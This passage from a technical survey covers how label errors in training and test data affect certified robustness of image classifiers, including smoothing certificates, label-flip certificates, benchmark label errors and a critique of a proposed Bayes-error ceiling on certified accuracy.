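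The first votes lost reduce the radius the most. A drop from 99% to 98% reduces it by about 0.14, while a drop from 91% to 90% reduces it by only 0.03. This image still counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but no longer at 1.0, so whether a published certified accuracy shows the loss depends on the radius chosen. The average certified radius includes the full reduction.

The pockets would have to be large to take away nine votes in a hundred. For a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a copy by a Euclidean distance of about 28, far beyond the certified radius. A small pocket next to the image would contain almost none of these copies, although an attacker could easily reach it in the underlying network. Attack results on an unsmoothed network therefore can't be converted into a loss of smoothed radius. Measuring that loss requires training the same network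 with and without label errors and counting the votes in each case.

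## Training a verifiable classifier on noisy or weak labels

Certified training applies each label to every image within the perturbation budget, not just to the training image as in ordinary training, so a wrong label affects a whole neighbourhood. This could make label errors more harmful than in an ordinary network. It could also make them less harmful, because a network that must predict the same class throughout each neighbourhood can't easily fit a wrong label on just one image.

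### One training step on a mislabelled image

The two-pixel classifier with the score s = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 correctly calls the image (0.6, 0.3) "bright", with a score of 1.0, but suppose the image's training label is "dark". One step of certified training with interval bounds and a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 then works as follows:

1. The allowed images form a square, with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
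2. Interval propagation puts the score between 0.6 and 1.4.
3. For the label "dark", the worst score is the highest one, 1.4. The logistic loss, log(1 + eˢ), is then 1.62. With the correct label, the worst score would be 0.6 and the loss only 0.44.
4. The gradient of the worst-case loss is 0.80 × (0.7, 0.2, 1) for the two weights and the offset. The factor 0.80 is the slope of the loss at 1.4, and (0.7, 0.2) is the corner of the square with the highest score.
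5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change from (3, −1) to about (2.94, −1.02) and the offset from −0.5 to −0.58.

The image's score falls from 1.0 to 0.88, and its certified radius falls from 0.25 to 0.22. If many such steps bring the highest score in the square below zero, the classifier classifies every image in it as "dark". The image then has a valid certificate for a wrong prediction.

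For any linear score with two classes, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y · s + ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|)))

where y is +1 for "bright" and −1 for "dark". The term −y · s depends on the label, so a wrong label makes training move the score in the wrong direction. The term with ε penalises large weights whatever the label is. Smaller weights make the score flatter, and a flat score can't easily give one image a different class from its neighbours.

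The image also changes the weights more than twice as much in this step when its label is wrong, because the slope of the loss is 0.80 with the wrong label and 0.35 with the correct one.

### Memorisation under a robustness constraint

The goal of certified training at budget ε is a certified radius of at least ε at every training image. Certified neighbourhoods with different predictions can't overlap, so no network can achieve this for two differently labelled images less than 2ε apart. For example, if one label is flipped in a set of near-identical video frames, no network could fit both that label and the other frames' labels at radius ε.

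Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled photographs are rarely so close together. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the worst image an attack finds, can memorise the CIFAR-10 training set at the usual budget of 8/255. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks on nearly 100% of its training images but only 46% of test images.

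Training for randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the images. If two images are a Euclidean distance s apart, even the best possible classifier confuses their noisy copies at a rate of Φ(−s/2σ), where Φ is the normal CDF. For σ = 0.25, this rate is 16% at a distance of 0.5 but practically zero at 7.8. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) treats two CIFAR-10 images as near-duplicates if they are less than 7.8 apart. A classifier trained with this much noise can therefore still memorise a flipped label for almost any image.

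When Carmon and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy under attack fell towards the end of training, a sign of overfitting. They saw no such overfitting when they trained with noise instead.

Networks trained with propagated bounds are more tightly constrained. The one that Melis and colleagues certified at 8/255 classified only about half of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network that has trouble learning the correct labels probably can't memorise many scattered wrong ones. It may still learn systematic errors, because a simple rule may be enough to fit them.

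### Certified-radius training with 45% of labels flipped

Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021), in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, trained networks to have a large certified radius and tested one of them on flipped labels. Their method estimates the smoothing radius during training without drawing noisy copies. It passes the mean and covariance of the noise through the network layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as normally distributed. If the mean scores of the top two classes differ by g and the variance of this difference is v, the estimated radius is

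R = σ · g / √v

In the two-pixel example, g is 1.0 and v is 10σ², so R is again 0.316, the exact radius. In a deep network, R is only an approximation. Zhen and colleagues certify the trained network with Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure.

The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a multiple of max(0, Γ − R), which penalises any radius R below a target Γ. The penalty applies only when the predicted class matches the training label, so a mislabelled image at first affects training only through the classification loss. Once the network fits the wrong label, the penalty enlarges the region around the image where the network predicts that label.

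To test noisy labels, they changed 45% of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class in the list, which is called pair flipping. They trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training set) as if all labels were correct, then dropped the classification loss for the 10% of images with the largest estimated radius.

The network averaged 80.8% test accuracy over the last ten epochs. Of six methods designed for noisy labels, one reached 82.8%, another reached 72.6%, and the other four scored between 48.2% and 58.1%. The network did not reproduce the label noise on test images, since a classifier that did would score about 55%.

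The result is consistent with the idea that a radius penalty makes label errors harder to memorise, but it doesn't separate the penalty's effect from that of dropping part of the classification loss. It is also a result about ordinary test accuracy, which is a poor guide to certified radii. With correct labels and σ = 0.25, the method had a certified accuracy of 80% at radius 0 and 55% at radius 0.5.

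This label noise could shrink the certified radii even if every prediction stayed correct. An image has its true label with probability 0.55 and the next class's label with probability 0.45. The usual classification loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is then 0.20/√2, or about 0.14.

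If the same 45% of errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would have probability 0.05. The margin could then be log(0.55/0.05), or 2.40, and the radius 1.70. For certificates based on margins, the pattern of the errors can matter more than the noise rate. Randomized smoothing uses only the predicted class for each noisy copy of the input, so a small but consistent margin reduces its certified radius less.

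### Weak labels on extra images

Robust training needs more data than ordinary training, and unlabelled images are easy to collect. One can train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to label the unlabelled ones, and then train a robust network on both. The pseudo-labels contain errors, so experiments with this method also test how wrong labels affect robust training.

The reason to expect it to work is a simple bound:

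adversarial risk ≤ error rate + share of images with an unstable prediction

A prediction is unstable if some change within the budget alters it, whether or not it was correct, so the second term doesn't depend on labels. It is often the larger term. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 46% under attack. The 13% error rate accounts for only a small part of its 54% adversarial risk. For certificates, the corresponding bound is

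certified accuracy ≥ accuracy + certification rate − 1

Uesato and colleagues varied the share of wrong pseudo-labels. They reserved 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels. They trained the robust network on another 20,000, of which 4,000 kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels. In one series, they trained the labelling classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. In the other, they replaced labels with random wrong classes. They then measured accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

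When the label errors were random, accuracy under attack hardly changed between error rates of 1% and 20%. At 50%, it had dropped by less than ten points and was still 8.0 points higher than with the best method that used only the 4,000 labelled images. When the errors were the classifier's own, accuracy under attack was roughly flat between error rates of 7% and 23%, and at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than with the labelled images alone.

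Ordinary training was much more sensitive to the classifier's errors. Each additional percentage point of wrong labels reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 0.78 points, as expected if the new network largely copies the old one.

These results seem to contradict Sanyal and colleagues, who found that adversarial error rises steeply with label noise, but their networks had no robust training and fitted every wrong label. In the pseudo-label experiment, robust training reduced the damage, and 4,000 labels were always correct. At the highest error rates, random errors also did slightly less harm than the classifier's own errors, probably because scattered errors have correctly labelled neighbours, while a classifier tends to make the same mistake on many similar images.

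All these figures come from attacks, and a stronger attack would lower them. Uesato and colleagues developed one that reduced the accuracy of their best network from 63.65% to 56.30%.

### Certified accuracy with pseudo-labels

Carmon and colleagues ran similar experiments with certificates. Their labelling classifier, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, had 96.0% test accuracy. They used it to label 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures gathered through web searches. The final network minimised

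−log p(y | x) + 6 · D(p(· | x), p(· | x + noise))

averaged over random noise with σ = 0.25. Here p(· | x) is the set of class probabilities at image x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such sets differ. The label y appears only in the first term. If the network learns a wrong label, however, the second term extends that answer to the noisy copies of the image.

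With the extra images, certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.435 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 77.9% to 80.7%. A Euclidean ball of this radius contains every change within a maximum-norm budget of 2/255. The certified accuracy of 63.8% is only about one point below the result Melis and colleagues reported for that budget seven years later.

The SVHN experiment separates the benefit of extra images from the harm done by their label errors. SVHN consists of labelled photographs of house numbers, with about 73,000 in the core training set and 531,000 in an extra set. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the core set alone, one with the extra images added under pseudo-labels, and one with the extra images added under their given labels. The pseudo-labels differed from the given labels on 1.6% of the extra images, or about 8,500. The table shows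 certified accuracy in per cent at four Euclidean radii.

| Training data | Radius 0 | 0.22 | 0.435 | 0.555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core set only | 90.1 | 80.2 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Core set and extra images with pseudo-labels | 93.2 | 84.5 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| Core set and extra images with given labels | 93.6 | 84.9 | 70.0 | 59.8 |

Using pseudo-labels instead of the given labels lowered certified accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points at every radius, while the extra images raised it by three to five. The drop could be chance, since repeated runs of the CIFAR-10 experiment varied by a similar amount. The pseudo-labels were much less useful in ordinary training on the same data, where they raised test accuracy from 96.6% to 97.1%, compared with 98.2% for the given labels.

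An error rate of 1.6% is low, so Carmon and colleagues also tested worse pseudo-labels by training the labelling classifier on only 2,000 to 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels. The total number of images stayed the same, so only the quality of the labels changed. With 8,000 true labels, certified accuracy about matched that of a network trained on all 50,000 true labels without extra images. The pseudo-labels in that case were probably wrong on more than 7% of images, since Uesato and colleagues had a 7% error rate with 20,000 labels.

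This experiment comes close to measuring certified accuracy as a function of the noise rate, but its label errors come from a classifier rather than from random flips or human mistakes. It also understates how many labels the whole process needs, because the separate classifier that selected the 500,000 images had used all the CIFAR-10 labels.

When Carmon and colleagues used the extra images only in the stability term, certified accuracy improved by much less than it did with pseudo-labels. Imperfect labels were therefore better than none, even though stability doesn't depend on labels. All of these certificates come from randomized smoothing, so they don't show how the same errors would affect training with interval or Lipschitz bounds.

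### When more images outweigh wrong labels

Both groups also analysed a simple model in which the trade-off between quantity and quality has an exact form. Images of two classes scatter normally around the points μ and −μ, and the label y is +1 or −1. The learner averages y · x over m training images and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. If a share η of the labels is wrong, regardless of how the individual images scatter, the weights are

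(1 − 2η) · μ + random error

because each wrong label contributes −μ instead of μ. The size of the random error is proportional to 1/√m and doesn't depend on η. Only the direction of the weights matters for the classifier, so m images with error rate η are worth about

(1 − 2η)² · m

correctly labelled ones. At an error rate of 10%, 100,000 images are worth 64,000. At 25% they are worth 25,000, and at 45% only 1,000. For a linear classifier the exact distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute, so the rule applies to certified accuracy as well.

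In this model, enough weakly labelled data can make up for any error rate below one half. Uesato and colleagues proved that a single correctly labelled image can start the process if the classes don't overlap too much. The process then needs as many unlabelled images, to within a constant factor, as an existing supervised method needs labelled ones. For the SVHN experiment, the rule implies that 531,000 images with 1.6% errors are equivalent to about 498,000 correctly labelled ones, which is consistent with the small loss in the table. This is only a rough check because SVHN has ten classes and the network isn't linear.

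More training data does not correct systematic label errors. If a labelling rule marks every white dog as a cat, a million more images labelled by the same rule would only make the network more confident in that mistake, and robust training would then give the wrong prediction a certified radius.

Extra images may also show none of the classes. A picture of a chair has no correct label in CIFAR-10, so any pseudo-label for it is wrong. Carmon and colleagues proved that, if only a share α of the extra images is relevant, the model needs 1/α² times as many images in total, or four times as many at α = 0.5.

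They tested this by replacing part of the 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection. With 80% of the original images kept, certified accuracy was close to that of the full set, and with 50% it was still noticeably higher than without any extra images. With 20% or none, it was lower than without extra images. Adversarial training was less sensitive, and even entirely random images didn't reduce its accuracy under attack.

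Uesato and colleagues found a similar limit when they added more images from the collection. Under their strongest attack, a network trained with 200,000 extra images reached 53.35% accuracy. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 48.99%, below the 52.58% of the best comparable network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images from the same collection and gained accuracy, but they had trained their selection classifier to recognise images that belong to none of the classes.

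### Certificates against flipped training labels

The experiments so far measure how label errors affect a finished network. Another kind of certificate covers the errors themselves, by proving that changing any r or fewer of the training labels would not have changed the prediction for a given test image.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a certificate by adding noise to the training labels instead of the pixels. In principle, one flips each label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, records its prediction for the test image and repeats this many times. The final prediction is the majority vote. If the winning class of two receives a share p of the votes, the vote can't change as long as the number of flipped labels r satisfies

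r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)))

The reason is the same as for noisy pixels. Two training sets that differ in a few labels look almost alike after random flipping, so the votes they produce can differ only slightly.

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the formula gives 0.92, which isn't enough to guarantee robustness to even one flip. A guarantee against 23 flips needs p to be within about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ of 1. No one could establish such a value by training classifiers on random samples of labels, even if compute weren't a constraint.

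Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the classifier. They first turn every image into a list of features with a network that has not seen the labels in question. A least-squares fit on these features then produces the classifier. For a given test image, the score of such a classifier is a weighted sum of the training labels,

score = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

where each y is 0 or 1 and the weights α depend only on the images. Flipping label i changes the score by αᵢ. Because the sum is linear, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables (the Chernoff bound) gives a guaranteed lower bound on p. The certificate is therefore deterministic, unlike the usual smoothing certificate, and needs no repeated training.

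Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs from ImageNet, has 1,800 training images. With an undefended classifier, an attacker could change more than 99% of the test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels for each. The smoothed classifier classified 81.3% of test images correctly with a certificate that flipping up to 23 labels would not change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, using features that another network had learned without labels, it achieved this for 50% of test images at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

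By comparison, about 9% of the human labels that Paleka and Sanyal used for CIFAR-10 were wrong, which would be 4,500 labels. The certificate covers so few flips because it holds for the worst possible choice of flips, which can differ for each test image. If at most r labels are wrong, the prediction matches that of a classifier trained in the same way on correct labels, though that classifier could still be wrong about the image.

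*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to neural networks trained by gradient descent. The method applies interval propagation to the training run. For each weight, it keeps an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached under the allowed label changes. After the last step, it propagates these weight intervals through the network for each test image and compares the bounds on the class scores, as in ordinary interval bound propagation.

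Suppose each batch contains 100 images and at most one label per batch is flipped. With the logistic loss, a flip changes that image's gradient for the offset by 1 and the batch average by 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, the offset is uncertain by 0.001 in either direction after the first step. From the second step on, the scores are uncertain too, so the intervals grow faster. Larger batches and shorter training keep the intervals narrow.

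Training with this method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the bounds can be very loose because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once. In a test with 128 points, ten parameters and one flipped label, it took 2.2 seconds and produced intervals with a total width of 339.7. Solving the whole training run as one exact optimisation problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

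On MNIST, the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues certified more test images than the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues when few labels were flipped. A third method, DPA, did better than the interval method in every comparison. DPA splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each and takes a majority vote, so each flipped label can change only one vote. The version compared used 3,000 networks and about 20 hours of computation, while the interval method took seconds.

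Their largest medical test used retinal scans. They trained a network to tell normal scans from abnormal ones, leaving out one disease class, and then retrained only the last layer with that class included. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 from the new class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network as long as fewer than 600 labels per batch were wrong. This guarantee covers only the labels used to retrain the last layer.

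### Why robustness to flipped labels doesn't cover changed pixels

F(D, x) denotes the prediction for image x by a classifier trained on data set D. A label-flip certificate proves, for a fixed image x, that F(D′, x) = F(D, x) for every data set D′ that differs from D in at most r labels. A pixel certificate proves, for fixed training data D, that F(D, x′) = F(D, x) for every image x′ within ε of x.

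A prediction can be robust to label flips but not to changes in the input, or the reverse. Suppose an image is a single brightness value and a classifier finds the nearest value in the training set and returns its most common label. If the training set has 1,000 images at 0.49 labelled "dark" and 1,000 at 0.51 labelled "bright", the prediction at 0.51 stays the same after any 499 label flips, but a brightness change of slightly more than 0.01 can alter it. If the training set instead has one "dark" image at 0.1 and one "bright" image at 0.9, the prediction at 0.9 stays the same for any brightness change smaller than 0.4, but a single label flip can alter it.

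The same gap appears in a real network tested on the retinal scans. Even with no wrong labels, a maximum-norm budget of 0.009, or about two brightness steps, reduced certified accuracy to below 50%. Sosnin and colleagues had pre-trained this network to resist small changes in its inputs. Because interval bounds are loose, some of the uncertified images may still be robust.

A joint guarantee has to allow for label errors and pixel changes in one calculation. In the two-pixel example, suppose possible label errors leave each weight and the offset uncertain by 0.1. The score at (0.6, 0.3) is then at least 2.9 × 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.81. Changing each pixel by up to ε can lower this bound by up to (2.9 + 1.1) · ε, so the prediction is guaranteed up to a radius of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for fixed weights. Sosnin and colleagues compute such bounds for backdoor attacks, in which an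 attacker alters both the training data and the test image.

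## Ambiguous images and wrong labels in the test set

Test labels only determine which certified predictions count as correct, and they can be unreliable in two ways. Some images have one right class but are labeled as another, which better annotation can fix. Others have no single right class. For example, a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog, and a photo of a desk with a computer mouse on it could be labeled "desk" or "mouse". Predictions and labels for these images will sometimes disagree, however careful the annotators are.

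### Uniform errors in the test labels

Let A be the true certified accuracy and B the share of images that have a certificate for a wrong prediction. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. An image in group A then counts as a success only if its label is right, which has probability 1 − η. An image in group B counts only if its wrong label happens to be the class that the network predicts, which has probability η/(K − 1). The test therefore reports

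measured certified accuracy = (1 − η)A + ηB/(K − 1)

With A = 60%, B = 5%, η = 5% and K = 10, the first term is 57.0% and the second is 0.03%, so the test reports 57.0%. The certification rate is A + B = 65% with or without the label errors. If the noise rate is known, the certification rate C makes it possible to recover the true figure:

A = (measured − ηC/(K − 1)) / (1 − ηK/(K − 1))

Uniform label errors rarely change which of two networks scores higher. At these values of η and K, they shrink a difference in true certified accuracy by about 6%. A network with lower true certified accuracy can score higher only if it certifies many more images, and a certification rate ten points higher offsets a deficit of only 0.06 points.

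Real label errors tend to occur on difficult images, which networks often misclassify or fail to certify regardless of the label. If the network in the example certifies the right class for only 30% of the mislabelled images, the errors lower its certified accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 3.

### Error rates in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets for label errors. An algorithm flagged images when a trained network assigned their label a low probability. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. The table gives the results for four image sets. The ImageNet results are for the validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set.

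| Test set | Images | Wrong labels found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

These counts are too low because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate is closer to 20%. That estimate includes ambiguous images as well as wrong labels. Of the unflagged images with label problems, more than half showed both the given class and another one, and the experts preferred a different single class for only a fifth.

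Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, marked every object that stands out at first sight and belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. About 12% of the original labels were wrong: 5.5% of images show one class other than the labelled one, 2.8% show several classes but not the labelled one, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), about 5% of images fell into this last group.

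The mislabelled images are hard to classify even with corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues used corrected labels to test ten current models on the mislabelled images that do show an ImageNet class, and the models reached only 29% to 46% accuracy.

Even small label error rates matter when methods have similar certified accuracy. The 54 known errors in CIFAR-10 can change a network's certified accuracy by up to 0.54 points, more than the average gain of 0.37 points that Melis and colleagues reported for their method on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST, their network had no correct certified prediction for 147 of 10,000 images at a budget of 0.1, and label errors could account for up to a tenth of those failures.

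Test sets derived from ImageNet may contain more label errors than the original. Volkov and colleagues measured how often the label contradicted two very different models when those models agreed with each other. The rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high on six derived sets as on ImageNet with corrected labels. They estimate from the difference that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in the same way, are wrong. The estimate assumes that both models make the same mistake equally often on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet. If the new images are harder, some of the apparent label errors are mistakes by the models.

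### When label errors change a ranking

Class-dependent label errors can reverse a ranking of networks because a network can learn them. Suppose 5% of the images in a test set are huskies labelled "wolf", and the training set has the same error. Network P does not learn the error, and certifies the right class for 60% of all images and for 60% of the mislabelled huskies. Network Q certifies the right class for 58% of the correctly labelled images, and certifies "wolf" for 60% of the mislabelled huskies.

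| | True certified accuracy | Measured certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network P | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Network Q | 55.1% | 58.1% |

Network Q scores best on the test because it repeats the annotators' mistake, and its certificates for those predictions are valid. A network can repeat label errors like this only if they follow a pattern simple enough to learn, such as labeling every dog in snow a wolf.

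There is evidence from ordinary accuracy that networks learn to reproduce labeling errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet networks on the 1,428 images for which most workers agreed on a class other than the original label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Across the whole corrected test set, the ranking barely changed, since these images make up only 2.9% of the images with a clear label. If their share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

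How these images were selected may explain part of the reversal. The algorithm used ResNet-50 to flag them, and the corrected label was always the alternative the algorithm had proposed. This favours ResNet-50 and similar networks, and ResNet-50 rose to second place.

The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and it changed the order of models on the full validation set. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 87.07%, and SigLIP2-g, which was trained on images and text, scored 86.74%. On the new labels, EfficientNetV2 scored 88.23% and SigLIP2-g scored 88.99%. The new scoring accepts any valid class for an image with several objects, so the change reflects ambiguous images as well as wrong labels.

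### Images with several right answers

One third of the ImageNet validation images show objects from more than one class. The original label often comes from the search query that found the image and may not name the most prominent object. A network that gives the stable and correct answer "desk" scores zero on that image if the label is "computer mouse".

Accepting several labels solves only part of the problem for certified accuracy. Suppose a network answers "desk" for the original image and "computer mouse" after a small change. Both answers are right, but the image can't be certified because the answer changed. A verifier would have to prove the weaker property that every answer within the perturbation budget is one of the valid classes.

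Other images show a single object but don't contain enough information to determine its class. The Bayes error measures how much this ambiguity lowers the best possible accuracy. If one image in ten has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, and all other images are clear, the Bayes error is 4%. No classifier, certified or not, can then have an expected accuracy above 96%.

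### The Bayes-error ceiling

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness lowers this limit much further. They spread each image's label evenly over all points within the perturbation budget. This convolves the data distribution D with a function v that is constant inside that neighbourhood and zero outside it. Their Theorem 1 states that optimising for certified robustness means fitting the convolved distribution, D′ = D * v, instead of D.

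Suppose each image is a single brightness value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right label is "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" above. The Bayes error is zero. At a budget of 0.1, the point 0.52 receives labels from all images between 0.42 and 0.62, of which 40% are dark and 60% bright, so no single prediction there can match all of them. Averaged over all points, the Bayes error of D′ is 5%.

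Spreading the labels never lowers the Bayes error (Theorem 2), because a separate best guess for each source image is right at least as often as one shared guess for all the images that reach the same point. Zhang and Sun calculated the increase for two artificial data sets with two-dimensional inputs, at a maximum-norm budget of 0.15. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, which consists of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, whose class densities change more sharply.

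The ceiling itself requires further steps:

1. Give each point its most likely class in D′.
2. Spread these classes over the neighbourhoods once more.
3. Count every point that now receives more than one class as lost, because it lies within the budget of a class boundary.
4. At all other points, subtract the probability that the label differs from the most likely class.

Steps 3 and 4 weight all shares by D′. In the brightness example, the lost points lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and hold 20% of the probability, so the ceiling is 80%. A classifier that switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.5 reaches this ceiling.

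Zhang and Sun calculated a ceiling of 85.72% for the Moons dataset, and a small network with certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, they calculated a ceiling of 67.49%. The best result they cite, from 2023, was 62.84%, and their own network reached 60.12%.

### Does the ceiling follow?

The proof of Theorem 1 does not account for a nonlinear step. Certified accuracy takes the share of each image's neighbourhood that the classifier assigns to the correct class and rounds it down, so 1 stays 1 and anything less becomes 0. Accuracy on D′ uses the unrounded share. With the boundary at 0.5, an image of brightness 0.45 has 75% of its neighbourhood on the correct side, so it contributes 0.75 to accuracy on D′ and nothing to certified accuracy.

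Zhang and Sun justify the step by the commutativity and associativity of convolution, but these rules don't apply to an expression that includes rounding. Different classifiers can be best for the two goals. If the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the dark images between 0.4 and 0.5 gain a correct certified prediction and the bright images between 0.6 and 0.7 lose theirs, so certified accuracy stays at 80%, but accuracy on D′ falls from 95% to 90%.

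A weaker statement can be proved. Rounding down never increases a number, so for every classifier

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy on D′ ≤ 1 − Bayes error of D′

This gives a valid upper bound of 90.76% for Moons, five points above the published ceiling.

The full formula can give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose dark images are distributed evenly between 0 and 0.4, and bright ones between 0.6 and 1. At a budget just under 0.1, a boundary at 0.5 gives every image a correct certified prediction, so the true limit is 100%. The formula first spreads the labels into the gap between the two groups, where they almost meet at 0.5. It then counts the spread-out probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as lost, although no image lies there. This gives a ceiling of about 94%, below the 100% that the boundary at 0.5 achieves.

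The formula therefore counts the budget twice, once when it spreads the labels and again when it removes the points near the boundary. It gave the right answer in the first brightness example because those images had no gap between the classes. The gap matters a great deal for photographs. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart, which is 27 times the budget of 2/255.

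### A stricter definition of robustness

The ceiling of 67.49% applies to the ordinary definition of robustness, under which a classifier is robust at an image x with label y if it returns y for every input within the budget. Zhang and Sun analyse a stricter definition that also requires the prediction at every image x′ within the budget to match every label that x′ can have with nonzero probability.

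By Theorem 3, no classifier is robust on an image that can have two labels, because one prediction can't match both. The share of images on which a classifier isn't robust is therefore at least the share with uncertain labels. With K classes, the share with uncertain labels is at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, because even the least certain image has a most likely class with probability 1/K or more. For ten classes and a Bayes error of 4.5%, every classifier lacks robustness on at least 5% of images.

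Under this definition, uniform label noise at any rate above zero lowers the ceiling to zero, because every image can receive every label and so has an uncertain label. The ceiling is zero whether one label in a million is wrong or one in ten. Under the ordinary definition, a network that is right and certified everywhere would still score 99.9999% in the first case and 90% in the second.

Zhang and Sun observed a similar drop when they sampled neighbours to check the stricter definition. As the sample grew, the network's figure fell from 84.24% to less than 10⁻⁷ on Moons and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that such large reductions may call for a different robustness requirement.

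They also point to CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels in which annotators disagree on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they labelled. If every disagreement counts as real uncertainty, Theorem 3 limits strict robustness on the whole labelled set to less than two thirds. One annotator clicking the wrong button is then enough to make a clear photograph count as uncertain, although such a mistake hardly matters under the ordinary definition.

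### The CIFAR-10 ceiling and later results

For CIFAR-10, the calculation also requires the probability density of each class, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample image and adds up the bumps. On two-dimensional data, many samples lie near each point, so the sum can approximate the true density. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the training set has only 5,000 images per class, so the estimate between those images depends mostly on the width of the bumps.

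The estimated Bayes error depends strongly on the width of the bumps. For example, two classes might have one image each, separated by a Euclidean distance of 7.8, the distance below which Carmon and colleagues treated CIFAR-10 images as near-duplicates. If the bumps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel value, the estimated Bayes error is 0.005%. If the standard deviation is 4, the estimate for the same two images is 16%.

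Given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, spreading the training labels by 2/255 without smoothing would produce no overlap between classes. The overlap in the estimate must therefore come from the smoothing, which means that the data alone don't determine a figure as precise as 67.49%. The true classes may still overlap, since unseen images may lie closer together.

Ambiguous images also explain little of the supposed loss. Zhang and Sun estimate Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, their ceiling implies a loss of 32.5 points, so at least 27 of them come from the calculated effect of the neighbourhoods.

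Recent networks verified with propagated bounds remain below the ceiling. In 2026, Melis and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% at 2/255, and the best figure in the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues was 64.54%. Higher figures from such networks, including 68.76% in one of Kaulen and colleagues' tests, are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies.

Randomized smoothing had passed Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% before they published it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained networks on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% on the full CIFAR-10 test set at a Euclidean radius of 0.435, which covers every maximum-norm change of up to 2/255. Zhang and Sun's ceiling is supposed to hold for every classifier, including one that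 takes a majority vote, as smoothing does. Each certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.1%, which is too small to account for the difference.

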